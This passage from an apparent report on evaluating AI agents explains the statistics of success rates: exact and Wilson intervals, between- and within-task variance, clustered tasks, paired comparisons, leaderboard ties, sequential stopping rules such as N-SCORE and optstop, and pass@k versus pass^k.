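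A more cautious company might ask for strong evidence that the rate is above 50%. To keep the risk of accepting an agent whose rate is exactly 50% to at most 5%, it has to require at least 9 passes in 10 attempts or 59 in 100. An agent with a rate of 60% meets the first requirement only 5% of the time and the second 62% of the time. Under such a rule, an agent often fails because the test was too short to show that its rate is above 50%.

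### Exact intervals and the case of no passes

Evaluators also need to work backwards from the number of passes to the success rates that could plausibly have produced it. The *exact binomial interval*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives this range. Suppose an agent passes 7 of 10 attempts. The lower limit is 35%, because at that success rate the agent would pass seven or more attempts only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 93%, because at that rate it would pass seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If evaluators used this method on many tests, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For 70 passes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%.

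When an agent fails every attempt, the upper bound on its success rate is easy to calculate. An agent with success rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 26%. Ten failures are therefore consistent with success rates up to about 26% at 95% confidence. (This bound is one-sided. The two-sided interval allows 2.5% for each end and reaches 31%.) Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. After n failures, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

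A low success rate can still matter to someone who can retry. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but an 87% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Similarly, ten passes in ten attempts show only that the success rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence level takes 299 passes without a failure.

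Many evaluators use a quicker interval, the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval has zero width when an agent passes none or all of its attempts, because the estimated standard error is then zero. The table compares this interval with the exact interval and with Wilson's interval, a better approximation from 1927.

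| Passes in 10 | Bell curve | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |
| 7 | 42% to 98% | 35% to 93% | 40% to 89% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated 80,000 small tests with known success rates. Even with 100 results per test, 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They instead recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, since exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. That extra width may be worth having when a mistaken claim would have serious consequences.

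Another popular method, the bootstrap, recalculates the average on many random resamples of the results. It has the same weakness, because resampling ten failures always gives ten failures. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals from 15 pass-or-fail scores contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

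### The variance of a benchmark average

Most benchmarks have many tasks, and an agent's success rate differs from task to task. Suppose an evaluator draws T tasks at random from a wider set in which the agent's average success rate is μ, and runs each task k times. The share of passes on task i, written xᵢ, can differ from μ because the task is unusually easy or hard, or because of luck:

xᵢ − μ = (pᵢ − μ) + (xᵢ − pᵢ)

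Here pᵢ is the agent's true success rate on the task. The luck in the second bracket averages zero on easy and hard tasks alike, so the brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add. Let B be the variance of pᵢ across tasks, called the *between-task variance*. A single attempt at task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and W, the *within-task variance*, is the average of this over tasks. Averaging k attempts divides W by k, and averaging T tasks divides everything by T:

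variance of the benchmark average = (B + W/k) / T

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for language model tests in general, and Milletarì and Kundu derive it for agents. For pass-or-fail scores, B and W always add to μ(1 − μ). If the average success rate μ is 0.5, they total 0.25, for example B = 0.15 and W = 0.10.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
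|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Going from one attempt per task to ten costs ten times as much and reduces the error by only one point. With 100 tasks, the error can never fall below √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points, however many attempts each task gets. Spreading the same 1,000 attempts over 1,000 tasks, one attempt each, would reduce it to 1.6 points.

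An evaluator with plenty of tasks should therefore try each of them once before trying any of them twice. Often, though, the tasks are the expensive part. If a new task costs a and an attempt costs b, the error for a given budget is smallest when

k = √((W/B) × (a/b))

With the variances above, a task that costs $500 to write and $5 to run is worth about eight attempts.

### How the variance divides in practice

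The split between B and W varies widely. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of how fast agents operate a computer, has 50 tasks. In five runs with standard input and output, one agent got full credit on 42 tasks every time, on two tasks in four of the runs, and on the other six in none. Nearly all the variance is between tasks, so by the formula, unlimited attempts would reduce the standard error only from 4.7 points to 4.6.

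*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040 for an agent on 87 tasks. Running each task many times instead of once would reduce the standard error of the average score only slightly, from 4.6 points to 4.1. Repetition would still be worth doing, because a single run can't show which tasks the agent passes consistently. Of the 24 tasks that the agent passed at least once in five attempts, it passed only 12 every time.

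Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found a case where repetition matters much more. They gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red, and ran each of 432 configurations of instructions, reasoning, time limit and model five times on each task. In 42% of cases, an agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. Even among runs that made a serious attempt, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for 54% of the variance in scores, and differences between configurations for only 46%. Averaging five runs cuts the variance between runs to a fifth, which raises the share due to configurations to about 81%. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs are enough to tell configurations apart on average, although the estimate for any single configuration remains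 rough.

A common mistake is to count repeated attempts as if they were new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 results as independent tasks gave 2.5. More attempts at the same tasks would lower that second figure further, even though the evaluator would learn nothing about other tasks.

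Miller advises against reducing W by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes its choices less random. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Suppose that at temperature zero the agent always passes the tasks it used to pass more than half the time, and always fails the rest. W falls to zero, but B triples to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce any of it.

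### This benchmark or a wider set of tasks

B belongs in the formula only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about tasks outside the benchmark. The choice of tasks adds no error to an estimate of the agent's success rate on these particular tasks, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, so the variance is W/(kT). In the example of 100 tasks, the standard error is 3.2 points with one attempt per task and 1.0 with ten.

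*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) has data that show how much the standard error depends on whether a score is meant to cover only the same tasks or similar tasks in general. A small coding agent made four attempts at each of 128 tasks and passed 103 of the 512 attempts. In a second session of the same size, it passed 97. Over all eight attempts, it never passed 83 of the tasks and always passed 10, so its results varied on only 35. The standard error is 1.0 points for a repeat on the same tasks, and the same figures imply about 3.0 points for similar tasks in general. The ordinary binomial formula, which treats the 512 attempts as independent and equally likely to pass, gives 1.75 points, which is too high for the same tasks and too low for similar ones.

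*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 language models, the method gave narrower uncertainty intervals for performance on similar questions than simple averages did. But it relies on extra assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, which an evaluator has to check.

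The method also estimates B and W separately. According to NIST, a set of models had the same average score, about 83%, on questions about tables of penguins and questions about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each penguin question, but the penguin questions differed more from one another. Repeated attempts would therefore help more on the fallacy questions, while adding questions would help more on the penguin set.

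### Tasks that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws. Tasks often come in groups, such as several bugs from one software project, and an agent that does well on one is likely to do well on the others. Suppose the tasks form equal groups of m, and the scores of any two tasks in a group have correlation r. The variance of the average then includes a contribution from every pair of tasks in the same group. Each task has m − 1 partners, so the variance grows by a factor of

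1 + (m − 1) × r

With 100 tasks in ten groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks in the same group, the variance of the mean score is 3.7 times what it would be if all the tasks were independent. With one attempt per task, the standard error rises from 5.0 points to 9.6, about the same as with 27 independent tasks.

For real benchmarks, evaluators can use *clustered standard errors*, which estimate these contributions from the scores. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

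SWE-bench Verified is heavily clustered. *Pairing Matters* (2026) counts 231 of its 500 problems from Django and only one from Flask, a smaller tool for building websites. Nearly half of an agent's score therefore depends on Django, which is fine for a company that uses Django but makes the score less useful for predicting how the agent would do on Python projects in general. Clustered standard errors may not fully account for the clustering because the benchmark covers only 12 projects, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found that even clustered errors are often too small when there is little data.

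Thinkingbox-Bench groups its tasks into just five business scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu's figures for Qwen3.8-27B imply a standard error of about 1.5 points for the model's overall average on tasks of these five kinds. For other kinds of business, the only evidence is the five scenario averages, which give a standard error of about 3.3 points. With so few scenarios, this standard error is itself uncertain, and a 95% interval would extend about 9 points on either side of the average.

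### Comparing two agents

To find out which of two agents is better, an evaluator should give both the same tasks and look at the difference in score on each one. A task that is hard for both then cancels out. For two agents, X and Y, the variance of the difference in their averages is

(D + Wₓ/k + Wᵧ/k) / T

where D is the variance across tasks of the difference between their true success rates. Suppose both agents have B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, as before, and their success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.8. Then D = 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.06. If the agents had separate sets of tasks, D would be 0.30.

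| Standard error of the difference, 100 tasks per agent | 1 attempt per task | 10 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 7.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Same tasks | 5.1 points | 2.8 points |

Repeated attempts help much more in a paired comparison than they did for a single average, because pairing has already removed most of the error from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern in real data. Across paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, random variation between attempts usually added more error than the choice of questions. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, pairing and averaging over attempts together reduced the smallest significant difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

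An evaluator can use the variance to plan a test before paying for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the number of tasks has to be about

T = 7.85 × (D + Wₓ/k + Wᵧ/k) / d²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

| True difference | Tasks needed with 1 attempt each | Tasks needed with 10 attempts each |
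|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 205 | 63 |
| 5 points | 817 | 252 |
| 3 points | 2,268 | 698 |
| 1 point | about 20,400 | about 6,300 |

Many agent benchmarks have between 50 and 500 tasks, so under these assumptions they can detect differences of 5 or 10 points but not of 1 or 2. D and W have to come from earlier data, and the required number of tasks is sensitive to them. In one example, Miller uses D = 1/9 and no luck in the attempts, and calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. But the example's assumptions imply D = 1/12, which reduces the number to 727.

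### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much agents' scores vary by chance in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026). They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve resulting agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each agent's setup stayed the same across its ten runs, but its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Qwen3-32B in the harness R2E-Gym scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. A developer who ran it once before and once after making a change could see its score rise by five points even if the change had no effect.

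The standard deviation of a single run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. This fits the formula well. With W = 0.10 and one attempt at each of 500 tasks, luck produces a standard deviation of √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores stable. For one agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests still cause tiny differences, which grow as the agent works. In two runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) at temperature zero. The wording of its next thought then differed slightly between the runs. It searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and solved the task only in the second.

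Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus also calculated how many full runs each agent needs for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Running two agents 36 times each requires 36,000 attempts.

Those numbers apply only to these 500 tasks. If D is 0.06, as in the earlier example, the choice of tasks alone gives the difference between two agents' scores a standard error of 1.1 points. Even after unlimited runs, a 2-point lead would then not be significant evidence of a lead on similar repair tasks. This error matters to a customer choosing an agent for other software, but not to a developer who only wants to know whether a change helped on this benchmark.

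### Ties at the top of the leaderboard

Leaderboards rank agents by small differences, so they are especially vulnerable to chance. In November 2026, Dong, Zhan and Hu compared every pair among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, using results from the start of September. None of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The ten agents' scores spanned only 3.6 points, while a difference had to be about 6.3 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. None of the 45 pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed significantly either.

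Testing all 45 pairs among ten equally good agents at the usual 5% level would produce about two false differences on average, so Dong, Zhan and Hu used Holm's correction, which demands much stronger evidence. The strongest difference counts only if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 0.11% of the time (5%/45). The threshold for the next is 5%/44, and so on until a difference fails. The method can still find real differences. When they applied their related grouping test to ten agents whose scores were 5.7 points apart, it separated all ten.

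Larger tests can also fail to separate models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the published scores of nine language models on the 14,042 exam questions of MMLU, using Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores and couldn't pair the models' answers to each question, so a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

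*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examines why the top agents on SWE-bench Verified are so hard to separate. The two leaders each solved 396 of the 500 problems. Both solved 378 and both failed 86, and only one agent solved each of the remaining 36, 18 apiece. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only those 36. If the agents were equally good, each of the 36 would be equally likely to go to either one, so one agent would have to solve at least 25 of them for the difference to be statistically significant. That is a lead of 14 problems, or 2.8 percentage points.

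Among the top thirty agents, none of the 29 pairs adjacent in the ranking differed significantly under McNemar's test. The top ten all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51. When Liu and colleagues removed problems on which the leading agents agreed, the spread of the top thirty scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, which made the leaderboard look more informative. The test still found no significant difference between adjacent agents, because it already ignored those problems.

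Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 problems of the same kind to show a significant difference between a typical pair of neighbouring agents near the top. About 900 could be enough if the two agents often disagreed on the problems and one of them won 60% of the disagreements. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 problems, 14 of the 23 pairs of neighbours differed significantly, but those agents' scores also ranged much more widely, from 0.2% to 52.6%.

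Failing to find a difference between two agents doesn't prove that they are equally good. To show that, an evaluator would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and collect enough data to rule out any larger gap. Liu and colleagues set no such margin and describe their groups of tied agents only as ones the test could not separate.

Ties also matter less for a success criterion with a fixed requirement than for a ranking. Each of the two leaders solved 79.2% of the problems, with a 95% Wilson interval from 75% to 83%, assuming the problems are independent. Both agents therefore comfortably meet a 70% requirement by the benchmark's own grading, even though these results don't show which is better.

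## Deciding when to stop testing

A 95% interval for an agent's success rate is reliable only if the evaluator chooses the number of attempts in advance and checks the result once. Many evaluators instead check the scores as they come in and stop when the agent meets the criterion. Each check is another opportunity for a weak agent to meet the criterion by luck, so it is much more likely to do so than if the evaluator had checked only once.

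### Five passes in a row

Suppose a criterion requires five passes in a row, and an agent has a 50% chance of passing each attempt. The chance that its first five attempts all pass is 0.5⁵, or 3%. But if the evaluator keeps testing and accepts the agent as soon as any five consecutive attempts pass, the agent has an 81% chance of being accepted within 100 attempts. If the evaluator instead split those attempts into 20 separate blocks of five, the chance that at least one block would be all passes is 47%, because this excludes runs that start in one block and end in the next.

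The average wait for such a run follows from a short argument. To pass r times in a row, an agent first has to pass r − 1 times in a row and then make one more attempt. With probability p that attempt passes, and otherwise the agent starts again from nothing. If Eᵣ is the average wait, then

Eᵣ = Eᵣ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eᵣ, so Eᵣ = (Eᵣ₋₁ + 1)/p

For p = 0.5, the average waits for runs of one to five are 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 attempts.

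| Success rate | First five attempts pass | Run of five within 100 attempts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 15% | 586 attempts |
| 50% | 3% | 81% | 62 attempts |
| 70% | 17% | 99.9% | 16 attempts |

An evaluator can compensate by requiring a longer run. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Consecutive Heads or Tails* gives the chance in 100 coin tosses as 55% for a run of six and 32% for a run of seven. The chance doesn't fall below 5% until the required run is ten. An agent with an 80% success rate would still achieve a run of ten within 100 attempts about 93% of the time. But the rule also needs a maximum number of attempts, because any agent that sometimes passes will eventually produce a run of any length.

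Rules based on an average over consecutive trials, such as CartPole's average of 195 steps over 100 attempts, have the same weakness when a developer watches the running average. Developers have a good reason to watch it while an agent is learning, because the agent changes and they want to know when it has become good enough. To avoid the problem, the developer can stop training once the agent meets the rule, then run a fixed number of new attempts and count only those. An agent with a 50% success rate that met the rule by luck has only about a 3% chance of succeeding on all five of five new attempts.

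The earlier run can't count towards the result, since the developer chose it because every attempt passed. The number of retests also needs a limit. If the developer retests after every failure, the same agent has a 27% chance of passing at least one of ten retests.

### Checking an interval again and again

Statisticians call repeatedly checking results during an evaluation "peeking". If two agents are equally good, an ordinary test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. If the evaluator applies the test at five evenly spaced points during the evaluation and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14%. With ten points, it rises to about 19%.

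In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how often stopping at the first significant result produces a false finding in poker, where luck dominates any single hand. They took 71,439 hands played by agents based on language models, shifted the payoffs so that they averaged zero, and drew 2,000 series of 5,000 hands each. A simulated evaluator checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. In 61% of the series, it reported an advantage or disadvantage that didn't exist, and half of these false reports came within the first 59 hands.

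A *confidence sequence* avoids the problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval has its stated reliability only if the number of attempts is chosen in advance, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point in the series at once. Li, Chen and Huang recalculated the 1,227 false reports with a confidence sequence, and the new interval contained zero in 1,226 of them. Others can make this kind of check only if the evaluator publishes the stopping rule, the interval's settings and every result up to the stopping point.

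The protection makes the intervals wider, so real differences take longer to detect. With a true advantage of 0.1 big blinds per hand (the big blind is poker's larger compulsory bet), the confidence sequence detected it in 81% of series, after a median of about 960 hands. This version is also only approximate. When it ran on its own for all 5,000 hands with no true effect, it falsely reported an effect in 10.4% of series instead of 5%.

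An older remedy is to use a few planned checkpoints and require stronger evidence at each. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977. With five checkpoints, a result must be significant at about the 1.6% level at any one of them to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. The method is simple, but the evaluator has to fix the number of checkpoints beforehand and collect enough results at each for the bell curve to be a good approximation.

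### How N-SCORE works

N-SCORE allows a check after every trial and makes no bell-curve assumption. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, designed it to find out whether a new control program for a robot earns a higher average score than an old one. Scores run from 0 to 1. The test has four steps:

1. Set the evidence to 1, and choose α, the acceptable risk of a false alarm.
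2. Choose a number x between 0 and 1.
3. Run each program once, and multiply the evidence by 1 + x × (new score − old score).
4. If the evidence has reached 1/α, stop and conclude that the new program is better. Otherwise go back to step 2, unless the trials have run out.

With α = 0.05, the evidence has to reach 20. Suppose x stays at 0.5 and each trial either passes or fails. The evidence grows by a factor of 1.5 if only the new program passes, halves if only the old one passes, and stays the same if they tie. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight to 25.6, so eight are enough. With one loss, the new program needs ten wins.

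*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares this kind of evidence to the winnings of a gambler who bets against the sceptical view, which here is that the new program is no better. The gambler stakes a share x of their money on each bet. With x = 1, five straight wins are enough, but one loss leaves the gambler with nothing. With x = 0.1, the gambler needs 32 straight wins.

### Why chance rarely reaches 20

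If the new program is no better, the difference in scores averages zero or less, so on average each multiplication leaves the evidence the same or smaller. Because the evidence starts at 1, its average over many imagined series never exceeds 1.

At any one moment, at most 5% of the series can be at 20 or above. No series can fall below zero, so a larger share would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

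To cover all moments at once, suppose each series keeps its evidence fixed after first reaching 20. This is the same as setting x to 0 from then on, so each step still leaves the average the same or lower. The average is therefore still at most 1, so at most 5% of series ever reach 20, however long testing continues. This result is called Ville's inequality.

 In the gambler's terms, no rule for when to leave the table can turn a fair or losing game into a winning one.

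The 5% is the risk of a false alarm when the new program is no better. *Beyond Binary Success* words its theorem as the chance that a given positive verdict is wrong, which is a different probability and can be much higher. Suppose a team tests 100 changes, ten of them real improvements, and the test detects eight of the ten. The other 90 changes can produce four or five false alarms, so about a third of the positive verdicts could be wrong.

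The evaluator can change x after every pair, as long as they choose it before seeing the next scores. N-SCORE uses earlier trials to estimate which x would make the evidence grow fastest. A poor choice slows the test but never makes it less reliable. For example, if the new program passes 80% of trials and the old one passes 50%, and their results are independent, the best x is 0.6 and the evidence typically reaches 20 after a little over 30 pairs. With x = 0.1, it would take about 110 pairs.

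The same argument works for one agent and a fixed requirement. After each attempt, the evaluator multiplies the evidence by 1 + x × (score − requirement), with x small enough that this factor never goes below zero. For a requirement of 50% and x = 1, a pass multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and a failure halves it. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each attempt, its evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, while the agent has an 81% chance of passing five times in a row within 100 attempts. According to *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026), companies already use tests of this kind to decide whether to release software.

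### Savings from partial credit

Snyder and colleagues replayed recorded trials from an earlier robotics study to see when N-SCORE would have stopped testing. The study covered five simulated tasks and five on real robots, such as cutting an apple. Each trial had a pass-or-fail result and a partial-credit score based on completed subtasks. STEP, in the table, is an earlier test designed for pass-or-fail results.

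| | Planned trials | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, pass or fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 388 | 286 |

With partial credit, N-SCORE needed 60% fewer trials in simulation and 26% fewer on real robots. Partial credit helps because a trial that both programs fail still gives evidence if one got further. It seems to matter more than the choice of test, since an older general method using partial credit needed only 260 trials on the real robots.

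On RoboArena, a larger set of robot trials, N-SCORE ranked four programs after 1,419 trials using progress scores. STEP used pass-or-fail results from the same trials, and after 1,979 it still couldn't tell which of two programs was better.

Partial credit and pass-or-fail scores measure different things, though. On the apple task, the partial-credit scores were enough to conclude after 29 trials per program that one program makes more progress on average, while no test reached a conclusion from the pass-or-fail results in 50. A program could make more progress on average and still finish the job less often, so a buyer who needs finished jobs should test the pass rate.

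The order of the trials can also affect the result. Suppose a benchmark lists its tasks by software project, and a new agent is better on the first project but worse on the rest. The evidence might reach 20 before the agent gets to the second project. Drawing tasks at random prevents this. Both agents can safely attempt the same task in each pair, because the correlation between their scores doesn't affect the average difference.

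### A set precision or a verdict

N-SCORE stops testing when it can give a verdict. An evaluator who has no requirement in mind and wants to know how good an agent is can instead stop when the estimate is precise enough. The two rules can lead to very different amounts of testing. The table gives approximate numbers of attempts for a requirement of 60%, using the one-agent version of the test with the best x for each agent.

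| True success rate | Estimate within 2.5 points | Verdict that the rate is above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 550 | 14 |
| 70% | 1,290 | 140 |
| 62% | 1,450 | 3,600 |

For the 90% agent, a precise estimate takes about 40 times as many attempts as reaching a verdict. For the 62% agent, the evaluator reaches the set precision before a verdict, with an interval of about 59.5% to 64.5%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, similarly notes that early stopping saves little when two models have close scores and may require running almost the full benchmark.

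Stopping at a verdict also distorts the estimate. A series that stops when it reaches 20 tends to stop after a lucky stretch, so its pass rate is usually too high. Stopping at a set precision causes less distortion for pass rates in the middle of the scale, where the width of the interval hardly depends on whether recent attempts passed. It causes more near 0%, where a string of failures narrows the interval, and near 100%, where a string of passes does.

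### optstop

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a tool that stops tests once their estimates reach a set precision. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. The tool stops repeating a task once the estimate of the agent's success rate on it is precise enough, and stops testing a group of tasks once the estimate of the group's average is precise enough. A statistical model combines the tasks in a group and lets their success rates differ, which is necessary because some tasks get more attempts than others.

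After each batch of results, optstop calculates a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability (97% by default) if the model's assumptions hold. In the main tests, optstop stopped testing a group once its interval was less than 5 points wide. It can also stop testing a group when the interval stops narrowing, but none of the main tests relied on this rule.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, most with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. All the planned trials ran, and optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have removed between 57.2% and 97.3% of the trials, averaging 81.1%. Scores from the trials before the stopping point differed from scores on all the trials by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

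The savings averaged 95% for continuous scores and 73% for pass-or-fail results. This fits the robot data, although the two kinds of score came from different benchmarks. All nine settings used exam questions or writing tasks, not long agent tasks. They also had ten planned attempts per task, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that stopping early saves less when fewer attempts are planned.

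A narrow interval can still miss the true rate. In simulations of the pass-or-fail model, intervals with a stated 94% probability of containing the true rate contained it only about 80% of the time. These simulations used fixed numbers of attempts, so early stopping didn't cause the shortfall. An evaluator with a firm requirement should be wary of a result that clears it by only a point or two.

Simpler stopping rules can distort scores more. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a page in its Inspect software documentation, lists skipping a task's remaining attempts after consistent results as a common use. Suppose an evaluator plans five attempts but stops if the first three agree. An agent with an 80% success rate on the task passes the first three 51% of the time, and the evaluator then records a perfect result. The recorded pass rate averages 84%. If the evaluator also assumes that the skipped attempts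 would have passed, the agent seems to pass all five 51% of the time, but the true figure is 33%.

### When successes are rare

Stopping a test early is riskiest when the agent rarely succeeds. An agent with a success rate of 0.65% has a 46% chance of failing 120 attempts in a row, so testers who stop there could miss an important ability, such as breaking into a computer network.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual interval must be less than 1 percentage point wide instead of 5. Pilditch tested this on simulated results with a true rate of 0.65%. Without the multiplication, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

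That simulation applied the caution to any estimate below 10%, but the released version applies it only below 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would be above that limit, so the default settings might still stop at 120 trials. An evaluator looking for a rare but dangerous ability can raise the limit, or set a minimum number of attempts based on the lowest success rate that would matter. If that rate is 1%, the minimum is 299 attempts, the fewest that give a 95% chance of at least one success.

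## Success of a group and success of each member

With enough attempts, an evaluator can measure an agent's average success rate on a benchmark almost exactly, but the agent's success rate on individual tasks can be far from that average. Readers who assume the average applies to each task make a similar mistake to those who hear that ten agents together solve 91% of a benchmark, or that "humans" can solve all of it, and conclude that one agent or one person can do the same.

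### Two agents that average 50%

Suppose agent A always passes half of a benchmark's tasks and always fails the other half, while agent B has a 50% chance of passing any task. Both average 50%, so one attempt at each task isn't enough to distinguish them. Over four attempts per task, A's result on each task never changes, while B's usually does.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
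| At least one pass in four (pass@4) | 50% | 94% |
| Four passes in four (pass^4) | 50% | 6% |

Agent A gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, so extra attempts change nothing. Agent B has a 50% chance of passing on each attempt, so over four attempts at any task it has a 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% chance of passing at least once and a 0.5⁴ = 6% chance of passing every time. "It succeeds half the time" therefore describes how agent B performs on each task, but doesn't describe agent A's performance on any single task.

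A programmer who can test each result and try again would do better with agent B. A company that can't check the results would prefer agent A, provided it can find out which tasks the agent passes.

If agents A and B each pass half the tasks on the first attempt, a second attempt at every task is enough to distinguish them. Agent A passes the same tasks again, while agent B passes only about half of the tasks it passed before. The share of tasks passed both times is therefore 50% for agent A and about 25% for agent B.

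### Why mixed success rates raise pass^k

Let p be an agent's success rate on one task and μ the average of p over all tasks. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of pᵏ over the tasks. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, this generally differs from μᵏ, and when it does, μᵏ is too low.

The case of two attempts is the easiest. The variance of p across tasks equals the average of p² minus μ², so

average of p² = μ² + variance of p

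The average of p² equals μ² plus the variance of p. A variance can't be negative, so the average is at least μ². Agent A's success rates are all 0 or 1 and have a variance of 0.25, so its average p² is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, or 50%. Agent B's success rates have no variance, so its average p² is 0.25, or 25%.

For larger k, compare the curve pᵏ with the straight line that touches it at μ. The curve bends upwards, so it never falls below the line:

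pᵏ ≥ μᵏ + kμᵏ⁻¹ × (p − μ)

Now average both sides over the tasks. The differences p − μ average zero, so the last term disappears:

average of pᵏ ≥ μᵏ

For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if the agent has the same success rate on every task. Since p lies between 0 and 1, pᵏ is never larger than p, so the average of pᵏ can't exceed μ. An agent that averages 50% therefore has a pass^4 between 6% (agent B) and 50% (agent A).

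The agent's pass@4 is between 50% and 94%, by the same argument applied to the failure rate, 1 − p. For a given average success rate, variation in success rates between tasks raises pass^k and lowers pass@k.

### The spread in Thinkingbox-Bench

Real agents resemble both A and B. Li and colleagues counted how many of their 507 business tasks each model passed in none, some or all of 20 attempts.

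| Model | Average pass rate | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra is much closer to agent A. GPT-6 Astra's results varied on only a quarter of the tasks, while Kimi-K3's varied on four fifths. GPT-6 Astra had 20 passes on each of 231 tasks. If its chance of passing were 58.3% on every task, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing even one such task.

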